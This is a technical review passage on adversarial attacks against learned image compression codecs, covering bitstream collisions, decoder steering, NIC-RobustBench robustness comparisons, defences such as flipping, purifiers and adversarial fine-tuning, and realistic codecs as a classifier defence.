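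### How natural the colliding images look

A person would usually recognise the source picture but would easily notice the damage. Averaged over all attempts, including failures, the altered images had an MS-SSIM of 0.71 to 0.75 with their sources and 0.11 to 0.18 with their targets. For comparison, the visibly altered images that Sui and colleagues made without their frequency penalty scored 0.83 on one codec. Changing only every third row may also leave a regular pattern that a simple filter could detect.

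The reported L2 distances are consistent with this. For successful attacks on one version of Factorized at quality 1, the altered ImageNet pictures were on average 0.53 from the source and 0.80 from the target, so the attacks had changed them a lot. On Hyperprior, the averages were 1.01 and 1.35.

It isn't clear how these distances translate into pixel levels. On Hyperprior, the altered CelebA images were on average 1.89 from their targets at quality 1. If pixel values were between 0 and 1, the distance could be at most 1.73, even with the differences in each pixel's three colours combined. Either the images were on another scale or the attack pushed pixels outside the valid range, which the published steps don't prevent because they include no clipping. If the scale gave pixels a variance of 1, a change of 0.53 is about half the typical contrast of a picture. If pixels left the valid range,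 some of the colliding images may be impossible to save as ordinary image files.

The three-pixel encoder shows why the range matters. With the other two pixels fixed at 0.8, setting the first to black (0) lowers the average only to 0.53. An average of 0.2 would require a value of −1.0. Real encoders do more than average pixels, so a valid collision may still exist, but the test should have kept pixel values within the range and rounded them to whole levels.

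### Collisions that carry over to another codec

Most collisions made on one version of Factorized also worked on the other. On CelebA, 96.7% transferred in one direction and 95.6% in the other. On ImageNet, about 90% transferred in each direction. No collision transferred between Factorized and Hyperprior.

The high rates are hard to explain. The two versions use different activation functions, so their latents for the same image should differ, and a collision requires every rounded latent to match. Madden and colleagues describe the file as extremely sensitive to small variations in the latent, and their defence relies on that sensitivity.

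### The limited-precision defence

Madden and colleagues found the defence by accident. Their attack produced no collisions until they switched off TF32, a graphics-card setting that speeds up calculations by keeping fewer digits. With TF32 on, the loss became just as small but the files hardly ever matched. They therefore propose storing some of the codec's latents or weights in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number instead of 32. In tests at quality 1 on CelebA and ImageNet, masked gradient descent never succeeded against this defence on any of the three codecs.

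A change in numerical precision can spoil a match by making a latent near a rounding boundary round differently, and one such latent among thousands is enough to change the file. For example, 5.4999 rounds to 5 in 32-bit arithmetic. Half precision can store only multiples of 1/256 between 4 and 8, so it stores 5.4999 as 5.5, which rounds to 6 under the usual rule for ties.

By the standard of adaptive attacks, the test was weak. Madden and colleagues applied their attack to the defended codecs, so it apparently did optimise through half-precision arithmetic. But they didn't change the attack to suit the defence, and there are several obvious changes to try:

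- Use a full-precision copy of the codec to compute the gradient and the half-precision codec to check for a match. This is a form of BPDA.
- Aim for the target's rounded latents instead of its unrounded ones. If the target's own latent is 5.4999, the original attack steers towards a value right beside the boundary, when it could aim for 5.
- Continue after the first match until every latent is, say, at least 0.1 from a boundary. This would do the job that κ does in the Carlini and Wagner attack.
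- When only a few latents disagree, repair them one at a time, as Carlini and Wagner repaired images after rounding.

The defence also doesn't remove the cause of collisions, since half precision doesn't increase the number of possible compressed files. The attack's loss was as low as before, so it was probably ending very near a collision. This looks like gradient masking, so the zero success rate is weak evidence that the defence would stop a determined attacker.

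Madden and colleagues argue that an attacker with a high-precision version gets a different file from the true one. This mismatch also affects honest users, because someone who checks a signature by compressing the picture again needs exactly the same arithmetic as the signer. Decoding already requires such agreement, and *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes guaranteeing it by running the part that computes the entropy coder's probabilities on an ordinary processor. But once every device computes the same result, the attacker can reproduce it too.

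### Three theorems about distance

Madden and colleagues also prove three theorems about how far apart two colliding images can be, measured by the root-mean-square difference per pixel, D. They replace rounding with a simpler model in which the codec keeps every latent above a threshold and discards the rest.

The first theorem covers conventional codecs with an orthogonal transform, which preserves distances as a rotation does. It assumes that all pixels are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two images with the same file then satisfy

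D ≤ √2 ≈ 1.41.

But √2 is also the expected distance between any two unrelated images of this kind, whether or not they share a file, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The paper's more detailed formula gives about 1.36 when the codec keeps one latent in 150. The assumption that pixels are independent is also unrealistic. Images with independent pixels look like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, which is why photographs compress well.

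The second theorem concerns neural encoders and uses the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the latents can change as the image changes. It gives a lower bound:

D ≥ (distance between the discarded latents) / L.

A larger L reduces the lower bound on the distance between colliding images, which allows them to be close together but doesn't force them to be. Madden and colleagues' conclusion that a larger L helps prevent harmful collisions therefore doesn't follow. In the two-pixel codec, replacing the factor of 20 with 2,000 makes L a hundred times larger, yet black and white still share a file.

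The third theorem gives an upper bound:

D ≤ √2·C, where C = max ‖x − x′‖ / ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖.

The bound assumes that the latents follow the same normal distribution. The constant C is large if two very different images can have similar latents, and infinite if they can have identical ones. A continuous encoder with fewer outputs than inputs always gives some pairs of images identical latents, so the bound is infinite and therefore uninformative. Madden and colleagues don't estimate C or L for any codec. The theorems therefore don't explain why the attack worked on neural codecs and failed on JPEG, and the evidence for the vulnerability is experimental.

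No one seems to have independently replicated or rebutted the work so far. Liang and colleagues credit it as the first collision attack of its kind but don't test it.

### Steering the decoder towards a chosen picture

A collision makes the decoder output exactly what it would output for the target. An attacker who only wants the decoded image to resemble the target doesn't need identical files. Chen and Ma attacked codecs this way in 2021, succeeding on small images of handwritten digits and also manipulating a chosen region of an image.

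In 2026, Liang and colleagues extended this to whole photographs from the Kodak set. Their attack is ordinary PGD except that it halves the step size after each fifth of the run. The step size starts at 0.01 on three codecs and 0.004 on the fourth.

To check that the attack needs both large and small steps, they ran PGD with fixed step sizes on one pair of images and compared its perturbation with a move straight towards the target, which looks like a faint watermark of the target and achieves little. With a step size of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the two changes rose to 0.82 within 30 iterations and was still 0.74 after 500, so the attack never found anything better. With a step size of 0.01, it also reached 0.82 but fell to 0.21 by the end. The larger steps moved the attack away from the watermark, but the decoded image still matched the target poorly.

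The table shows the results on the four codecs. The PSNR compares the decoded image with the target, with a budget of 0.10, or about 25 levels out of 255. The file sizes are in bits per pixel and come from a separate test with a budget of 0.08.

| Codec | PSNR to target | File size, unaltered | File size, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC (2025) | 23.2 dB | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| HiFi-VRIC (2022) | 21.9 dB | 1.03 | encoding took over 5 minutes |
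| DCAE (2025) | 20.1 dB | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| CCA (2024) | 18.3 dB | 0.72 | 4.6 |

With the more vulnerable codecs, the decoded images clearly show the target's content, but they are rough copies. A budget of 0.10 guarantees only a PSNR of at least 20 dB between the altered input and its source, so the input can be about as far from the source as the output is from the target. Where encoding finished, the files were also 6 to 24 times as large, which a service could easily notice. A collision would not cause this growth, because its compressed file is identical to the target's.

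Steering can also take nearly as much computation as training a small model. The attack needed between 500 and 40,000 steps per image, and it depends on a lucky starting point.

The manipulated images are also fragile. Saving them as JPEG at quality 90 before passing them to the codec stopped the attack, and the output then matched the target at only about 12 dB. Liang and colleagues then included a differentiable version of JPEG in the optimisation, as an adaptive attacker would. The match recovered to 19.9 dB on LALIC and 17.0 dB on HiFi-VRIC, but only to 15.0 dB on DCAE and 14.0 dB on CCA. In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel partly undid the manipulation on all three codecs tested.

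An attacker who can intercept the compressed data can change it directly, without hiding anything in a photograph. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) studies an attacker who reads and rewrites the latents on their way to the receiver so that the decoder produces a picture of the attacker's choice. A digital signature on the transmitted data would expose that change but not a collision, since the signed data are the same for both pictures.

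## What makes a compression model hold up under attack?

The same attack affects some codecs far more than others. The broadest comparison so far is NIC-RobustBench, by Bychkov and colleagues. Its March 2026 version covers 47 variants from ten codec families, mostly the same designs at different bitrates. It combines these with eight attacks, six objectives and nine defences, and took about 25,000 GPU hours.

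The table shows how vulnerable the codecs were to an attack that maximised the difference between the adversarial image and its decoded version. The scores are the Δ and δ from the earlier section, computed with VMAF instead of PSNR. VMAF is a quality score trained to match human ratings, and it normally runs from 0 to 100. Δ measures how far the codec amplified the attacker's change, and δ measures the loss in reproduction quality, so higher scores mean a weaker codec.

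| Codec | Δ | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Hyperprior | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Attention | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Factorized | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Mean-scale hyperprior | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high operation point | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| LIC-TCM | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base operation point | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Anchor | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| QRes-VAE | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 |

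The weakest codec, CDC, reconstructs pictures with a diffusion model. HiFiC trains its decoder against a second network trained to distinguish decoded pictures from real ones, so the decoder learns to synthesize convincing texture.

A codec that resists attacks with one objective can fail under attacks with another. Context has the best scores in the table, but Bychkov and colleagues found its family the most vulnerable to attacks on file size. Liu and colleagues' results agree, as their attack enlarged Context's files 56-fold. Attacks aimed only at picture quality can also enlarge files. On the high-bitrate version of QRes-VAE, they added an average of 16 bits per pixel.

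These scores average over all the attacks, so a codec looks better if some of them fail on it. On the same version of QRes-VAE, the iterated sign method amplified the change by an average of 20.1 dB, while under PGD the codec suppressed it by 3.9 dB. The two methods differ mainly in PGD's random start, so the gap probably reflects how the attacks ran rather than how robust the codec is. Taking the worst result for each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for classifiers, would avoid this problem.

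### Size, bitrate or design?

Bychkov and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more against models with more weights. The rank correlation between number of weights and average attack success was 0.724, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order by size and by vulnerability. The researchers suggest that more weights give an attack more pathways to exploit.

The correlation is strong, but size, bitrate and design vary together in this collection. The larger models are mostly newer designs, and within a family, the versions for higher bitrates usually have more weights. Variants of one codec also share most of their design, yet each appears to count as a separate case in the correlation.

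Comparing Anchor with Attention helps test whether size itself causes the weakness, because Attention is Anchor with extra modules and so has more weights. If size were the cause, Attention should do worse. Their Δ scores are close at low quality levels, but Anchor scores 18.0 and Attention 3.9 at level 4, and 26.7 and 3.6 at level 6, so the larger model is much more robust at those two levels. A cleaner experiment would train one design at several widths for the same bitrate.

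Mądry and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust, but they trained those classifiers against PGD. Bychkov and colleagues found no publicly available codec trained on adversarial examples, so the two results don't conflict. Extra capacity may help only networks trained to resist attacks.

Bychkov and colleagues also conclude that, within a family, the versions that compress hardest are the most robust. Zhu and colleagues' results pointed the same way, but whether the benchmark supports this conclusion depends on the score. These are the figures for JPEG AI's high operation point, averaged over the attacks, where SSIM is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images:

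| Bitrate | Δ (VMAF) | Δ (SSIM) | δ (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.9 | −0.099 | 2.3 dB |
| Second | 8.6 | −0.125 | 3.8 dB |
| Third | 3.8 | −0.111 | 6.2 dB |
| Highest | 1.4 | 0.071 | 10.3 dB |

By VMAF the lowest bitrate is the most vulnerable, and by PSNR it is the safest. ELIC and LIC-TCM show the same disagreement.

The PSNR column makes high bitrates look weaker than they are because decibels are logarithmic. Suppose an attack adds a mean squared error of 0.001 to the decoded picture. A codec that starts at 30 dB already has an error of 0.001, so its error doubles and it loses 3 dB. A codec that starts at 40 dB has an error of 0.0001, so it loses more than 10 dB from the same added error. Stronger compression is therefore safer for some codecs, such as Anchor, but not as a general rule.

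The evidence that generative codecs are weaker has a similar problem. Bychkov and colleagues class CDC, HiFiC and QRes-VAE as generative. They include QRes-VAE because it is a variational autoencoder, but so is Hyperprior, one of the most robust codecs in the benchmark. They also compare QRes-VAE with ELIC, which has a similar number of weights and which they don't class as generative. The two have almost the same Δ at their lowest bitrates (17.4 and 17.2), and QRes-VAE's average is worse because of its highest-bitrate version, at 24.7. The evidence is stronger for CDC, which did badly at every bitrate.

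### How robust is JPEG AI?

Many of the same researchers had tested earlier versions of the new standard in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024), which compared versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 with other neural codecs. They found JPEG AI relatively robust, and version 6.1 more robust than 5.1. Attacks often cause false colours in the decoded picture, but JPEG AI produced fewer of these than the other codecs, and each new version produced fewer than the last. It was most vulnerable to attacks that optimised only the brightness of the image.

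JPEG AI surrounds its core network with extra tools, such as filters that sharpen edges or correct colour. In this test, Kovalev and colleagues attacked only the core network, to make the gradients easier to compute, and then measured the damage to both the core network and the complete codec. The attacker therefore had less than full access, and an attack that also optimised through the filters might do more harm to the complete codec.

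The standard has two operation points, base and high. The high point uses a more elaborate entropy model and decoder. In 2024 it was less robust than the base point, but in NIC-RobustBench, which tests version 7.1, it has better VMAF scores. At the highest bitrate, however, its PSNR fell by 10.3 dB under attack, compared with 7.7 dB for the base point, so which point is more robust still depends on the measure.

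JPEG AI's overall rank also depends on the score. Among the thirteen codecs in the first table, its high operation point ranks third by the score the 2024 study used, which NIC-RobustBench calls δ, and sixth by Δ. Kovalev and colleagues also found that adversarial images made for one version of JPEG AI worked on others, so a manufacturer can't rely on an update to stop an attack.

### Defences placed around a codec

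The nine defences in NIC-RobustBench change the image before compression and, where possible, reverse the change after decoding, without altering the codec's weights. The attack is supposed to be adaptive, meaning that the attacker optimises a function that includes the defence. The table lists each defence and the time it needs to prepare one Kodak photograph.

| Defence | What it does before compression | Time |
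|---|---|---|
| Flip | reverses both axes of the image | 0.8 ms |
| Random roll | shifts the image, wrapping the edge around | 0.5 ms |
| Random rotation | pads the image and turns it by a random angle | 4.2 ms |
| Random colour reorder | swaps the colour channels | 0.4 ms |
| Random ensemble | applies ten random rolls, rotations and colour swaps | 0.5 ms |
| Geometric self-ensemble | tries eight flips and rotations and keeps the best | 200 ms |
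| MPRNet | restores the image with a neural network | 52 ms |
| DISCO | rebuilds each pixel from learned local features | 173 ms |
| DiffPure | cleans the image with a diffusion model | 307 ms |

Flipping an image takes almost no computation and is exactly reversible, and Bychkov and colleagues found it an effective defence. They explain that perturbations made for the original image don't transfer to the flipped one, which would be true if the attacker didn't know about the flip. An attacker who does know can flip the photograph, attack the ordinary codec and flip the result back. The decoded picture should then be about as damaged as it would be without the defence, unless the codec is more stable on flipped photographs. Any large benefit from a fixed flip therefore suggests that the attacker didn't make full use of knowing about it.

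Random choices are harder to predict, but an attacker can average the gradient over many of them with Expectation over Transformation. Bychkov and colleagues' formula for their adaptive attack does not include this average. The random defences also reduce image quality. Rotation blurs the picture slightly because the new pixels fall between the old ones, and rolling puts opposite edges of the photograph side by side, which is unlike anything in the codec's training data.

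Geometric self-ensemble, which Chen and Ma proposed for codecs, compresses and decodes the image in eight orientations and keeps the one whose decoded picture is closest to the input. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation that works in all eight. If the original orientation is one of the eight, the method can't increase the picture's mean squared error. It requires more computing time and three bits to record the orientation. Because it selects by picture error, it doesn't directly protect against attacks on file size.

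Chen and Ma rejected two simpler defences, resizing the image and reducing its bit depth, because both damage every picture, attacked or not. For example, storing each pixel value in four bits instead of eight limits the PSNR to about 34 dB even if the codec adds no error.

DiffPure, DISCO and MPRNet are purifiers, designed to remove the perturbation from an image before the codec compresses it. In the benchmark, DISCO gave the best average protection and DiffPure gave the most consistent protection. But genuine detail that a purifier removes cannot be restored after decoding, and purifiers can also add flaws, which sometimes enlarge the file. In many cases, the undefended codec gave a better balance of quality and file size, even on adversarial images.

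Diffusion purifiers are also hard to attack properly. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to break one that protected an image classifier. They first trained a simpler network to imitate the purifier and followed its gradient, with a budget of 8/255, but this didn't lower accuracy. They then computed the gradient through a version of the purifier with only nine diffusion steps and averaged over its randomness. This second attack lowered accuracy to about 28% on 64 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and took two days on two A100 graphics processors. A benchmark with dozens of codecs can't easily include attacks that take this much computation, so DiffPure's good results there may be partly because it is hard to attack.

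### Changing the codec itself

A designer can instead build robustness into the codec. Liu and colleagues, whose attack enlarges files, proposed a factorised attention model, which adds the attention modules that help newer codecs compress well to the fixed probabilities of Factorized. Because the probabilities are fixed, an attacker has no side information to corrupt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Factorized's files were the hardest to enlarge among the six standard codecs. Bychkov and colleagues report that the new model was the most stable architecture Liu and colleagues tested.

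This defence is a different codec, and it doesn't hide its gradients from a whitebox attacker. It compresses less efficiently because it has no hyperprior. It also protects only file size, and Factorized had the worst distortion in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Adversarial fine-tuning applies adversarial training to a finished codec. The designer makes adversarial images against the codec's current weights and continues training on them. The designer also has to choose whether the codec should learn to reproduce the adversarial image, perturbation included, or to return the clean original. This choice doesn't arise with classifiers, because the altered image keeps its original label. Reproducing the adversarial image fits a codec's normal task better, since a codec that removes fine patterns may also remove real texture.

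Chen and Ma recommend adversarial training along with self-ensemble, and show that adversarial training also helps when there is no attacker. They compressed and decoded a photograph 50 times, much as happens when people repeatedly edit and share a picture online. Defects built up until they were plainly visible with an ordinary Hyperprior codec, but not with JPEG. Adversarial retraining removed these defects. Gradient masking can't explain the improvement, because no gradient-based attack was involved.

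In Chen and Ma's threat model, the attacker has the codec and its parameters. If the codec is retrained, the attacker must have the new weights, because adversarial images made for the old codec could fail on the new one even if new images would succeed. The limited-precision defence against bitstream collisions must also be tested with a new attack for the same reason.

### Compression as a defence for classifiers

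Lossy compression discards detail that people barely notice, and adversarial perturbations are made of such detail. Researchers have therefore tried passing images through a codec before classifying them, to remove the perturbations.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested this with ordinary JPEG. Their classifier labelled 58% of unaltered images correctly. The smallest perturbations they tried cut accuracy to 23%, and JPEG compression raised it to 48%. With the largest perturbations, JPEG raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported better results with JPEG2000, especially at high compression, and attributed them mainly to its suppression of fine detail.

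The attacks in the 2016 test ignored the compression step. Shin and Song later bypassed the defence entirely by making JPEG differentiable, and Athalye and colleagues broke a similar defence with BPDA.

Räber and colleagues asked whether neural codecs do better, and in particular whether realism helps. A codec is realistic if its decoded pictures, taken together, are hard to distinguish from natural photographs. They needn't match the originals closely. If compression discards the exact pattern of a tree's leaves, a realistic decoder invents plausible leaves, while an ordinary one leaves a blur. Designers can train for this by adding a term to the rate-distortion loss:

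L = R + λ·D − β·(realism).

Two of the codecs tested, MRIC and CRDR, let the user change β without changing networks. Hyperprior and HiFiC served as another pair, with low and high realism respectively. Räber and colleagues placed each codec before a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier and ran several attacks, most of them with full knowledge of the codec. The table gives accuracy under the most effective attack at a budget of 8/255.

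| Codec before the classifier | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 6.7% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 12.2% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 21.1% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 21.2% |

The realistic member of each pair did better under attack. Part of the gap exists before any attack, because many images are already misclassified after CRDR compresses them with low realism. But accuracy under attack is 34% of accuracy without an attack at high realism and 19% at low realism, so starting accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap.

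HiFiC is near the bottom of NIC-RobustBench but does better than Hyperprior here. NIC-RobustBench penalises a codec when the decoded picture changes, while a classifier only has to recognise the object. An attack may make a realistic decoder invent different leaves on a tree, but the classifier can still recognise the tree. Invented detail like this would be a serious error in a medical scan or a piece of evidence.

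### Is realism another case of gradient masking?

The ordinary test, running PGD through the codec, can be very misleading, as it was for Hyperprior. It left the classifier's accuracy at 78.7%, the same as without an attack. Replacing the codec's gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result, so the true gradient was useless to the attack. When Räber and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate the codec and used the substitute's gradient in a form of BPDA, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

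For the realistic codecs, they argue from three kinds of evidence that masking isn't the main cause. First, PGD through CRDR succeeds with a large budget (16/255) and 400 steps, reducing accuracy at high realism to 1.3%. Second, the loss surface is about equally rough at low and high realism, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone. Third, attacks with substitute gradients do not remove the advantage of high realism.

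The number of steps matters a great deal, however. Most of the attacks through the codec used only ten. Räber and colleagues repeated the attack on CRDR with more steps, on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
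| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

High realism kept its lead, but it lost almost three quarters of its apparent robustness at 8/255, and accuracy was still falling slowly at 400 steps.

Räber and colleagues also concede in their appendix that some masking remains. The best attack on CRDR at high realism took its gradient from the same codec at a lower realism setting, which should not happen if the true gradient works well. At 16/255, the substitute network reduced accuracy to 8.0%, compared with 13.9% for ten steps of PGD through the codec. An important check is missing, because none of the attacks on the combined codec and classifier was a gradient-free search such as Square Attack. The experiments give good evidence that realism makes these attacks harder, but they don't rule out gradient masking as part of the reason.

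The same four researchers had claimed in an earlier paper that compressing an image repeatedly strengthens the defence. They now found that the apparent improvement came mostly from masking. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.9% under an attack that computed its gradient through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% under one that computed it through a single round.

Adversarial training still protects a classifier better than compression does. Räber and colleagues used CRDR to compress images before passing them to eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and this lowered the accuracy of every model, with or without an attack. For one of them, a Swin-L network, adding the codec reduced accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 65.1% to 60.2%.
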